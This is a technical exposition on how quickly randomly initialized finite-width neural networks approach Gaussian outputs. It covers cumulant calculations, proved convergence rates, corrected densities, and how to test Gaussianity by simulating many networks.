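The limit theorems guarantee that a wide enough network is nearly Gaussian, but they do not show whether 100 units per layer is wide enough. For Gaussian weights, a short calculation is often enough to find out, because a preactivation is exactly Gaussian given the layer below, and all of the error comes from its random variance $S$. The width needed also depends on the network's depth.

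### The fourth cumulant after several layers

Given $S$, a preactivation $z$ at one input has fourth moment $3S^2$. Its fourth cumulant is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[z^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2=3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]-3\,\mathbb{E}[S]^2=3\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

In the standard example, we can compute $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ exactly at any depth. Given the layer below, the preactivations in a hidden layer are $\sqrt S\,G_j$ with independent standard normal $G_j$. ReLU satisfies $\phi(\sqrt S\,G_j)=\sqrt S\,\phi(G_j)$, so the random variance of the next layer is

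$$S'=S\cdot A,\qquad A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(G_j)^2,$$

and $A$ is independent of $S$. The first hidden layer has $S=1$. After $l$ hidden layers, $S$ is a product of $l$ independent averages, each with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[S^2]=(1+5/n)^l$, and the fourth cumulant is

$$\kappa_4=3\Big[\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^l-1\Big].$$

| Hidden layers $l$ | $\kappa_4$ at width 100 | $\kappa_4$ at width 1,000 |
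|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.12 |

When $l$ is much smaller than $n$, $\kappa_4$ is close to $15\,l/n$, so the error depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. A network with 80 hidden layers of width 1,000 has $\kappa_4=1.47$, almost the same as a network with 8 hidden layers of width 100.

If the widths differ, the product becomes $\prod_k(1+5/n_k)$, and a single narrow layer can account for most of $\kappa_4$. Seven layers of width 1,000 and one of width 20 give $\kappa_4=0.88$, about seven times the value for eight layers of width 1,000.

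### From the cumulant to probabilities

A fourth cumulant of 0.15 is hard to interpret by itself, so we turn it into a density. Let $g_s$ be the density of $N(0,s)$. The density of the preactivation is $\mathbb{E}[g_S(x)]$, and $g_s$ satisfies the heat equation $\partial g_s/\partial s=\frac12g_s''$. If we expand in $S$ around its mean of 1, the first-order term vanishes, and the second-order term is $\frac12\mathrm{Var}(S)\cdot\frac14g_1''''(x)$. Differentiating the normal density four times multiplies it by $x^4-6x^2+3$, so

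$$p(x)\approx\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\Big].$$

The bracket exceeds 1 when $|x|<0.74$ and when $|x|>2.33$, so the network's output is more often close to zero or very large than a Gaussian's, and less often in between.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event $0.74<|z|<2.33$, and integrating the correction over it gives a distance of about $0.058\,\kappa_4$, or $0.88\,l/n$. For one hidden layer of width 100, no probability is off by more than about 0.9 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a ReLU network's width must be at least about 88 times its number of hidden layers to keep this error under one percentage point.

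The rule becomes inaccurate when the error is large, because higher-order terms then matter. At width 100 with eight hidden layers, it gives a distance of 8 percentage points, while the true distance is about 6.

The relative error is much larger in the tails. At width 100, the chance that the output exceeds 3 in absolute value rises from 0.37% after one hidden layer to about 0.9% after eight, which is more than three times the Gaussian value of 0.27%.

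### Error accumulates only for some activation functions

The proportional growth with depth comes from ReLU's scaling property. For other activation functions, consider the variance recursion $K'=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ with $z\sim N(0,K)$, and let $\chi=dK'/dK$ be its derivative. If $v$ is the limit of $n\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$ in one layer, then its value in the next is

$$v'=C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\phi(z)^2\big)+\chi^2\,v.$$

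Nica and Ortmann prove a version of this recursion for any finite set of inputs. The first term is the noise from averaging over the $n$ units of the current layer. The second is the noise from earlier layers, which the current layer multiplies by $\chi^2$.

The table applies the recursion to four activation functions, with $C_W=1$ and no biases. Each function satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=1$ for standard normal $z$, so the variance stays at 1. The last two columns show $n\kappa_4$ to leading order.

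| $\phi(u)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(\phi(z)^2)$ | $\chi$ | $n\kappa_4$, 1 hidden layer | $n\kappa_4$, 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt2\max(u,0)$ | 5 | 1 | 15 | 120 |
| $u$ | 2 | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| $1.593\tanh(u)$ | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| $\sqrt2$ if $u>0$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the scaled $\tanh$, each layer passes on only about a fifth of the variance it receives from the layer below, and the error at a single input hardly grows with depth. With the step function, each layer passes on none of this variance, because a unit is active with probability $1/2$ whatever the value of $S$.

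Celli's *Wide neural networks with general weights* gives explicit bounds on the distance to the Gaussian. For Gaussian weights, one input and suitable weight and bias variances, this distance is at most of order $L/n$ for ReLU and linear networks with $L$ hidden layers, and at most of order $1/n$ for the perceptron activation, a step function.

### When depth grows in proportion to width

For ReLU and linear networks, the errors add up until the Gaussian limit itself fails. In the standard example, take logarithms of the product:

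$$\ln S=\sum_{k=1}^{l}\ln A_k .$$

Each $\ln A_k$ has mean close to $-5/(2n)$ and variance close to $5/n$. (A layer with no active unit would make $S$ zero, but this has probability $2^{-n}$ in each layer, which is negligible here.) Now let $l$ and $n$ go to infinity together with $l/n\to c$. The central limit theorem applies to this sum over layers, and $\ln S$ converges to a normal variable with mean $-5c/2$ and variance $5c$. The random variance is therefore log-normal in the limit, and the output converges to

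$$e^{Y/2}\,G,\qquad Y\sim N\big(-\tfrac52c,\;5c\big),$$

where $G$ is an independent standard normal variable. This is a mixture of Gaussians, and it is Gaussian only if $c=0$. For linear networks the same argument applies with 2 in place of 5.

The central limit theorem thus applies twice, once across the units of a layer and once across the layers. If $l/n\to0$, then $S\to1$ and the output at one input is Gaussian in the limit even though the depth goes to infinity.

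The mixture can be far from Gaussian. At $c=1$, the mean of $S$ over networks is still 1, but its median is $e^{-2.5}\approx0.08$. The fourth moment of the output is $3e^5\approx445$, compared with 3 for a standard normal. If depth grows faster than width, $S$ converges to 0 in probability, so the output does too, even though its variance is 1 for every network in the sequence.

Nica and Ortmann credit the log-normal variance to a 2020 paper by Hanin and Nica. That paper also describes the exact distribution of one output at one input as a Gaussian whose random variance is a product of independent factors. Mufan Li, Nica and Daniel Roy later studied residual ReLU networks whose depth and width grow together.

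With several inputs, a calculation to first order in $1/n$ can miss an effect altogether once the depth is comparable to the width. Take a linear network of width 32 and two orthogonal inputs of equal length. To first order in $1/n$, the squares of a unit's output at the first input and another unit's output at the second are uncorrelated at every depth. Nica and Ortmann's exact formula for their covariance is

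$$\frac13\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^l+2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^l-3\Big],$$

which is about 0.06 after eight layers. Their simulations of $2^{16}$ networks match the exact formula.

Less is known about growing depth when the weights are not Gaussian. Celli proves that a network with a Lipschitz activation function and general independent weights still becomes Gaussian if its depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, under a condition on how fast the moments of the weights grow. The cube root of $\log_2 n$ is only 2.7 at a width of one million, and reaches 10 only at a width of $2^{1000}$. Celli notes that the restriction on depth is not sharp in several special cases, as the bounds of order $L/n$ show.

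### Proved rates for Gaussian weights

Most theorems on the size of the error assume that the depth is fixed and all widths grow in proportion to $n$. They bound the distance between the network's output and its Gaussian limit in total variation, in the convex distance or in a Wasserstein distance. The convex distance compares probabilities only on convex sets, so it is never larger than total variation. The Wasserstein-$p$ distance extends the earlier Wasserstein distance to a general exponent $p$, and is the smallest value of $(\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^p)^{1/p}$ over all pairings of draws $X$ and $Y$ from the two distributions.

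In the standard example, the corrected density gives a Wasserstein-2 distance of about $1.53/n$, or 0.015 for one hidden layer of width 100. A simpler estimate uses the same normal variable $G$ for both distributions and compares $\sqrt S\,G$ with $G$. The root mean square difference is about $\frac12\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and equals 0.11 at the same width. This pairing overestimates the distance because values of $S$ above and below 1 have opposite effects on the density, and these effects cancel to first order.

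Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, turn this cancellation into a general inequality. Let $K$ be the limiting covariance matrix at a list of inputs, and suppose that it is invertible. Then both the total variation and the Wasserstein-2 distance are at most

$$C_3\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[S]-K\big\|+C_4\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|S-K\|^8\Big)^{1/4},$$

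with constants that depend only on $K$ and its size. The mean of $S$ differs from $K$ by order $1/n$. The entries of $S-K$ are of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the eighth moment is of order $n^{-4}$, and its fourth root is of order $1/n$. The whole bound is therefore of order $1/n$. To prove it, Celli and Peccati bound the relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ that controls both distances.

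The order $1/n$ cannot be improved. In the standard example with one hidden layer, $\mathbb{E}[\cos z] = \mathbb{E}[e^{-S/2}]$, which exceeds the Gaussian value $e^{-1/2}$ by about $0.38/n$. Since $|\cos z| \le 1$, the total variation distance is at least about $0.19/n$.

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved matching upper and lower bounds of order $1/n$ for one output at one input. For several inputs they proved only a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the convex distance, and conjectured that the true order was $1/n$. Celli and Peccati's total variation bound confirms this when the limiting covariance is invertible, because the convex distance is never larger than total variation. For the network's output as a whole function, the best bound in Favaro and colleagues' paper is of order $n^{-1/8}$, in Wasserstein distances based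 on Sobolev or supremum norms.

The invertibility condition is mild. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, it holds for any distinct inputs when the biases have positive variance. Without biases, it still holds if the inputs are nonzero and no two are proportional. It fails for pairs such as $x$ and $2x$ in a ReLU network without biases.

### Why skewed weights slow the convergence

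For general weights, the best proved rates are of order $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate in the central limit theorem. They cannot reach $1/n$ without further assumptions because of skewness.

Suppose that a weight is $\xi/\sqrt n$, where $\xi$ has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment $\mu_3$. With one hidden layer, the third moment of the output is

$$n\cdot\frac{\mu_3}{n^{3/2}}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^3]=\frac{\mu_3\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^3]}{\sqrt n}.$$

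If the weights are symmetric, $\mu_3=0$ and the leading error comes from the fourth cumulant, which is of order $1/n$. If they are skewed, the density has a correction of order $n^{-1/2}$ that makes one tail heavier than the other.

Suppose the output weights in the standard example are exponential variables with their mean subtracted, divided by $\sqrt n$. Then $\mu_3=2$, and the total variation distance is about $0.57/\sqrt n$. At width 100 this is 0.057, compared with 0.009 for Gaussian weights. The network with exponential weights needs a width of about 4,200 to match the error of the Gaussian one at width 100.

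Skewed weights between hidden layers also cause error, even if the output weights are Gaussian. A skewed preactivation doesn't generally have half of its mean square on the positive side, so the factor $\sqrt2$ no longer keeps the variance at 1. With two hidden layers and the same exponential weights between them, the output variance is about $1+1.2/\sqrt n$ instead of 1, or 12% too high at width 100.

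Non-Gaussian weights can reduce the error. If the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt n$ with equal probability, the fourth cumulant after one hidden layer is $3/n$, a fifth of its value for Gaussian weights.

### Proved rates for general weights

For one input, Celli proves a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in the Wasserstein-1 distance and in the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. (The paper's abstract lists total variation instead of the Kolmogorov distance.) The theorem assumes Gaussian biases of positive variance. Convergence in total variation requires some smoothing, such as Gaussian biases provide. For example, the output of a network of sign units with output weights $\pm1/\sqrt n$ and no output bias takes at most $n+1$ values, so its total variation distance from any nondegenerate Gaussian is 1 at every width. For several inputs, Celli obtains the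 same rate in the convex distance.

Giovagnini and colleagues use their replacement of weights by Gaussian ones to bound the Wasserstein-2 distance at one input, but their paper gives two different rates. The introduction states a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$. The theorem, as printed, bounds the distance by a constant times

$$\frac1{\sqrt{n_L}}+\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac1{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big)^{1/4},$$

which is of order $n^{-1/8}$ when all widths equal $n$. The proof supports the introduction. It bounds the distance by the square roots of $\mathbb{E}|S-K|^2$ and $\mathbb{E}|S-K|^4$, and shows that both moments are at most of order $\sum_k n_k^{-1/2}$. Taking the square root gives $n^{-1/4}$, so the outer exponent in the theorem should apparently be $1/2$. Even this is probably not the true rate, since $\mathbb{E}|S-K|^2$ is of order $1/n$ in examples such as the standard one.

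Balasubramanian and Ross prove a much slower rate, but under weaker conditions. With $L$ hidden layers and weights that have finite moments of every order, their bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance is of order $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. With three hidden layers the exponent is about $1/216$, so halving the bound would take a network about $10^{65}$ times as wide. The exponent is small because of the method of proof, which first compares averages of functions with three bounded derivatives and then smooths a general Lipschitz function to return to the Wasserstein distance. The smoothing multiplies the exponent by $1/3$, and another technical step multiplies it by $1/2$. The induction repeats both steps in every layer, so each layer divides the exponent by six. The advantage of this method is that the theorem covers proportional inputs.

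The table collects these results.

| Source | Weights | Inputs | Distance | Rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | one | total variation | $n^{-1}$, optimal | polynomial growth |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | several | convex | $n^{-1/2}$ | polynomial growth |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian | several | total variation, Wasserstein-2 | $n^{-1}$, optimal | polynomial growth, invertible covariance |
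| Celli | general | one | Kolmogorov, Wasserstein-1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | Lipschitz, Gaussian biases |
| Celli | general | several | convex | $n^{-1/2}$ | as above, with conditions on the covariance and on $\phi'$ |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | general, Gaussian first layer | one | total variation, Wasserstein-1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | Gaussian biases, bounded $\phi$ with three bounded derivatives |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | general, Gaussian first layer | one | Wasserstein-2 | $n^{-1/4}$, from the proof | as above, or no biases and a smoother $\phi$ |
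| Balasubramanian and Ross | general | several | Wasserstein-1 | $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ | Lipschitz |

All of these rates omit constants that can grow with depth. For the standard example, the calculation at the start of the section is more informative than the general bounds because it gives the constant.

### A corrected density

Including the fourth-cumulant term in the density removes most of the Gaussian's error. Nica and Ortmann call the resulting density para-Gaussian and prove that, for Gaussian weights and a fixed layer, it lowers the total variation error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. The theorem covers any fixed number of units and inputs if the activation function grows no faster than a polynomial and the limiting kernel is invertible on the inputs in every layer.

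The proof extends the expansion in $S$ used above. Let $f$ be a bounded test function, and consider its expected value under a Gaussian with covariance $\bar S+t(S-\bar S)$, where $\bar S$ is the mean of $S$. At $t=0$ this is the Gaussian approximation. At $t=1$, averaging over $S$ gives the network itself. Nica and Ortmann expand in $t$ and average each term:

1. The first-order term averages to zero because $S-\bar S$ has mean zero.
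2. The second-order term is the fourth-cumulant correction, of order $1/n$.
3. The third-order term involves third moments of $S-\bar S$, which are of order $n^{-2}$, and the remainder is no larger.

Sums of independent, symmetric terms have the same two rates when the terms have a bounded density. The odd cumulants of these sums also vanish, so the first correction comes from the fourth cumulant.

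In the standard example with one hidden layer of width 100, the expected value of $\cos z$ is 0.61028. The Gaussian approximation gives 0.60653, and the corrected density gives 0.61032, an error about 90 times smaller.

Nica and Ortmann simulated the standard example at width 100, drawing $2^{24}$ samples of a single preactivation after 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers. The gap between the histogram and the Gaussian density grew with depth, and the corrected density fit the histogram better than the Gaussian did.

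But the correction also becomes less accurate with depth. After eight layers at width 100, it gives $|z|>3$ a probability of 1.2%, while the true value is about 0.9%. The factor $x^4-6x^2+3$ has its minimum of $-6$ at $x=\pm\sqrt3$, so the corrected density becomes negative there once $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4. At width 100, this happens with 18 or more hidden layers. The formula then still integrates to 1 but is not a probability density.

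For several inputs, the correction depends on the mean of $S$ and the covariances between its entries. Nica and Ortmann give recursions that compute both from layer to layer, accurately enough to be useful at order $1/n$. For ReLU, the recursions require numerical integration. In simulations of ReLU networks of width 64 and up to 32 layers, they were accurate while $l/n$ was small but underestimated the cumulants for larger $l/n$.

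We can also include more terms. Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proves that an expansion with $2m-1$ correction terms has a total variation error of order $n^{-m}$, for every $m\ge1$. This rate is optimal when the expansion is centred on the mean of $S$. For one output at one input with limiting variance 1, the approximating density is

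$$\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[1+\sum_{k=1}^{2m-1}\frac{\mathbb{E}[(S-1)^k]}{k!\,2^k}\,\mathrm{He}_{2k}(x)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{He}_j$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $j$, the polynomial that appears when we differentiate the normal density $j$ times. The term with $k=2$ is the fourth-cumulant correction. The weights below the last layer can be non-Gaussian with finite moments if $\phi$ is Lipschitz, because the proof only requires the output to be Gaussian given the last hidden layer. In that case the term with $k=1$ absorbs the shift in variance that skewed weights cause.

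Adding terms to the expansion does not always improve the approximation at a given width. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, Celli found that the fourth-degree correction improved on the Gaussian at width 20, while an expansion up to degree 8 needed a width of around 1,000. Celli attributes this to the strong oscillations of high-degree Hermite polynomials, but an apparent error in the printed coefficient of $\mathrm{He}_8$ may also have contributed. For large $n$, the printed coefficient is close to $25/(64n)$, while the formula above gives $\mathbb{E}[(S-1)^4]/384$, which is close to $25/(128n^2)$. At width 20, where lower-order terms also matter, the printed value is 0.039 and the formula gives 0.00067, a factor of about 58.

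The corrected density can serve as a prior in Bayesian inference. If the likelihood is bounded and continuous and has a positive average under the limiting Gaussian, the posterior from Celli's expansion differs from the network's exact posterior by order $n^{-m}$ in total variation. With the infinite-width Gaussian prior, the difference is of order $1/n$. For a Gaussian likelihood, the corrected posterior can be written explicitly as a Gaussian density times a polynomial.

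## Testing the Gaussian claim by simulation

The exact error formula for the standard example does not cover other activation functions, weight distributions or connection patterns, and many networks are easier to simulate than to calculate. The Gaussian claim is about how the output varies over random draws of the parameters, so one randomly drawn network gives one observation at each input, however many units it has.

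### The mistake of pooling units

The most common mistake is to sample a single wide network, feed it one input and plot a histogram of all the preactivations in a layer. If the weights are Gaussian, those preactivations are independent draws from $N(0,S)$ given the layer below, so their histogram is a bell curve whether or not the claim holds.

Suppose the first hidden layer of the standard example has only 3 units and the second has 10,000. In seven networks out of eight, the 10,000 second-layer preactivations form an almost perfect bell curve. In the eighth, all three first-layer units are inactive, so every second-layer preactivation is zero. The spread of the curve differs from one network to the next, however, and over many networks a single preactivation has a fourth moment of 8, where a standard normal has 3.

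If the weights are not Gaussian, pooling the outputs of one network does test for departures from a Gaussian, but it does not capture the randomness of $S$. Such departures can be measured by the excess kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and equals the fourth cumulant when the variance is 1. With one hidden layer of width 100 and output weights of $\pm0.1$ with equal probability, the pooled outputs of one network have an excess kurtosis of about $-0.12$. Over many networks, the randomness of $S$ adds 0.15, so the true value for one output is 0.03.

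### A procedure

1. Fix up to about ten inputs with different lengths and angles. No two should be proportional, because a ReLU network without biases then has a singular kernel matrix.
2. Draw $N$ networks independently. Evaluate each one at all the inputs with the same parameters, and record one output unit. The result is a table with $N$ rows and one column per input.
3. Compare the average of $f(x)f(x')$ over the networks with $K(x,x')$ for every pair of inputs.
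4. Use the kernel matrix to turn each row into uncorrelated values of variance 1, and project the rows onto random unit vectors.
5. For each projection, compute the excess kurtosis and draw a quantile plot, which sets the sorted values against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. A Gaussian gives a straight line.
6. Repeat with all the widths doubled, and doubled again.

In step 3, the standard error of an entry is about

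$$\sqrt{\frac{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')+K(x,x')^2}{N}},$$

or 0.014 for a variance of 1 with 10,000 networks. This comparison catches mistakes of scale, such as leaving out the factor $\sqrt2$. It rarely detects finite width. With two hidden layers of width 100, the output covariance at two orthogonal inputs is only about 0.003 below the kernel, and detecting that gap at three standard errors takes about 1.4 million networks.

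Step 4 applies the Cramér–Wold method to data. The network of sign units shows why testing single inputs is not enough. At two orthogonal inputs, a projection in the direction $(\cos a,\sin a)$ has an excess kurtosis of $3\sin^2(2a)/n$. This is zero along the axes, which correspond to single inputs, and averages $1.5/n$ over random directions. If we test 20 projections and flag any whose estimated excess kurtosis is more than three standard errors from zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%.

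Using more inputs makes the test more demanding. For one hidden layer of $n$ units and polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that an existing bound on the joint Wasserstein-2 distance at $m$ inputs is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The bound therefore does not guarantee a small distance when $m = n$. Dividing the distance by $\sqrt m$ gives an error per input and removes the growth with $m$.

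Step 6 is needed because the claim is about a limit, and every finite network deviates from that limit. If the limit is Gaussian and the weights are symmetric, the excess kurtosis roughly halves each time the widths double. If the excess kurtosis settles at a nonzero value, the limit is not Gaussian.

### How many networks

For a Gaussian sample, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/N}$. To detect a true value $\kappa$ at three standard errors, we therefore need

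$$N\approx\frac{9\cdot24}{\kappa^2}=\frac{216}{\kappa^2}.$$

For the standard example with one hidden layer of width 100, $\kappa=0.15$ and $N$ is about 9,600.

| Width | Hidden layers | Excess kurtosis | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 9,600 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.31 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.65 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 960,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.12 | 14,500 |

As a rule of thumb for ReLU networks, the number of sampled networks needed to detect a departure from Gaussian outputs is about the square of the ratio of width to depth. A simulation of a few thousand networks will therefore nearly always make the outputs of a wide, shallow network look Gaussian.

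These numbers give only about an even chance of detection, because the estimate falls below the true value about half the time. In the first row, the network's heavier tails also raise the standard error from $\sqrt{24/N}$ to about $\sqrt{36/N}$. We need about 22,000 networks for a 90% chance of detection in that row.

When the weights above the first layer are Gaussian, we do not have to draw the weight matrices, because at a single input the next layer's preactivations are $\sqrt S$ times independent standard normal variables. A layer of width 1,000 then needs 1,000 random numbers instead of a million. This makes large samples practical, such as the $2^{24}$ that Nica and Ortmann drew per layer.

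The other shortcut is to record $S$. The excess kurtosis is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathbb{E}[S]^2$, and in the first row of the table, about 20 networks give as precise an estimate of it as 9,600 outputs. But this shortcut requires the output to be exactly Gaussian given the last hidden layer, so it cannot replace the full test for weights that don't meet this condition.

The sample kurtosis is unreliable when the depth is comparable to the width. For equal depth and width, both large, most of the output's fourth moment of about 445 comes from networks with $S$ near 1,800, and only about four networks per million have an $S$ that large. A sample of 10,000 networks will usually contain none of them and will give a far smaller kurtosis. The quantile plot is safer because it also shows the large excess of outputs near zero.

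### What each failure looks like

| Cause | Sign in the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with infinite variance | The sample variance never settles, and a few outliers dwarf the other outputs | With Cauchy output weights, the sample variance grows in proportion to $N$, and the sample kurtosis averages about $N/2$ |
| A fixed number of connections per unit | Many outputs are exactly zero | 22% of outputs with three connections on average |
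| One narrow layer | The squares of two outputs are correlated, even after the other layers widen | Correlation of 0.14 for a layer of 10 units |
| Depth comparable to width | The excess kurtosis grows with every layer | From 0.15 to 1.43 between one and eight ReLU layers of width 100 |
| Skewed weights | The third moment is not zero, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ | Skewness of 0.45 for exponential output weights at width 100 |
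| Non-Gaussian output bias | The excess kurtosis stays the same at all large widths | $-0.5$ for a bias of $\pm1$ |

Exact zeros are worth counting because a histogram can hide them in its central bar. Dependence between units can also produce them. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (Wolinski and Arbel, 2022) gives an example with two linear hidden units and weights of $\pm1$, whose output is zero half the time for the same reason as the sum of Rosenthal's pair.

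Measuring the correlation between squared outputs is a legitimate way to use many output units. At width 100 this correlation is 0.023, and detecting it with a single pair of outputs takes about 17,000 networks. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the number of networks needed to about 370.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and Bayesian predictions

Matthews and colleagues tested their theorem in 2018 by comparing all the inputs at once. They drew 10 inputs in four dimensions, evaluated 2,000 random ReLU networks at them, and drew 2,000 samples from the limiting Gaussian process at the same inputs. For a network's vector of outputs $u$ and a Gaussian-process vector $v$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

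$$\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v),$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are independent copies and $k(u,v)=e^{-2\|u-v\|^2}$. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are equal. To give the numbers a scale, they plotted the discrepancy between two Gaussian processes whose covariance functions had length scales differing by a factor of two. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

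The discrepancy fell as the networks widened, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Networks with hidden-layer widths in the ratio 1:2:3 or 3:2:1 came closer to the limit than networks whose hidden layers all had the narrowest of those widths. This fits the formula for the standard example, in which the order of the layers does not matter.

A discrepancy between priors doesn't necessarily affect predictions, so they also compared Bayesian posteriors. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The Gaussian process agreed closely with the network on five of six small data sets, which had between 3 and 100 training points. The finite network predicted clearly better on the sixth, a data set on the water resistance of yachts, which had the most input dimensions (six). On one of the other data sets, sampling the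 network's posterior took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

The close agreement at width 50 is surprising because the standard example with three layers of that width has an excess kurtosis of about 1. Part of the reason may be that the data remove some of the randomness. If the random covariance were only a random multiple of the kernel, that multiple would cancel from the posterior mean when the observation noise is small. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the small data sets limit how far the result extends.

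### Are preactivations Gaussian at practical widths?

With enough networks, a histogram can also test a corrected density. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, drew a million networks at each width, with hidden layers of $n$ and $2n$ units, and fed them one image of a handwritten digit. His prediction with the fourth-cumulant correction matched the histograms down to about $n=10$ for linear networks and $n=30$ for ReLU. The formulas for the standard example and its linear counterpart give an excess kurtosis of about 1.0 for the linear networks at $n=10$ and 0.8 for the ReLU networks at $n=30$, so the correction stopped working at a similar departure from a Gaussian in both cases.

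Wolinski and Arbel tested the plain Gaussian claim with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic $D$ is the Kolmogorov distance between the sample and the normal distribution, and the test rejects at the 5% level if $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the sample size. (Their paper prints this inequality reversed, but their plots use it correctly.) They fed one image to networks of 100 layers, with 10,000 draws of the parameters. The test rejected the Gaussian for ReLU at widths 10, 100 and 1,000, but for $\tanh$ only at width 10. They conclude that the claim of Gaussian preactivations is largely false for ReLU but true for $\tanh$ at moderate widths.

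Both results agree with the error calculations. From the corrected density, the true gap is about $0.023\,\kappa$, so with 10,000 networks the excess kurtosis must be about 0.6 to reach the threshold. In a ReLU network of width 1,000, it passes 0.6 after about 36 layers. For $\tanh$ with their weight and bias variances, the recursion for the random variance gives an excess kurtosis of about $5.5/n$ in deep layers, which is 0.55 at width 10, close to the required 0.6, and 0.055 at width 100, far below it. The $\tanh$ networks of width 100 are not exactly Gaussian either, but their error is too small for this test to detect.

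The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects slightly heavy tails poorly. For $\kappa=0.15$, the true gap equals the threshold only at about 156,000 networks, while the excess kurtosis reaches the 5% level at about 4,100. Wolinski and Arbel also standardized each sample by its own mean and standard deviation, which makes $D$ smaller. Hubert Lilliefors showed in 1967 that this lowers the correct threshold to about $0.89/\sqrt N$. Their rejections therefore remain valid, but the test was less sensitive than its nominal level suggests.

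Whether a test rejects also depends on the sample size. Wolinski and Arbel designed activation functions that should keep preactivations Gaussian at any width. They drew weights $W$ with $P(|W|>t)=e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta>2$, and chose $\phi$ so that $W\phi(X)$ is very nearly standard normal when $X$ is. A sum of independent such terms is then also very nearly normal, though in deeper layers the terms are dependent. In a one-layer simulation with 10 million samples, the test still rejected the Gaussian for units with fewer than 30 inputs. They note that with 18,000 samples the rejection threshold would have been about 0.01, above every value of the test statistic they measured for these functions.

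Failing to reject normality does not prove that a distribution is Gaussian, so a confidence bound is more informative. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the empirical distribution function of $N$ independent samples lies within $1.36/\sqrt N$ of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 95%. If 10,000 networks give a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of $D=0.008$ from a fully specified normal distribution, the true distance is at most about 0.022, with 95% confidence.

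Sampling noise is an even bigger problem when measuring how fast the error shrinks. Giovagnini and colleagues simulated networks with three hidden layers, sigmoid activation and Laplace-distributed weights above the first layer, at widths from 16 to 8,192. At each width $n$, they estimated the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances to the limit from $50n$ networks and repeated this six times. Because the sample size is proportional to the width, noise alone makes the measured distances fall like $1/\sqrt n$. The true error should fall faster, like $1/n$, because the Laplace distribution is symmetric.

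At width 16, the true Kolmogorov distance between the outputs and a Gaussian is probably around 0.01, but comparing 800 outputs with 800 Gaussian samples gives about 0.04 even if the two distributions are identical. This sampling noise is larger relative to the true distance at larger widths, so these simulations are consistent with the proved rates but cannot confirm them. To measure an error of order $1/n$, the number of networks has to grow faster than $n^2$.
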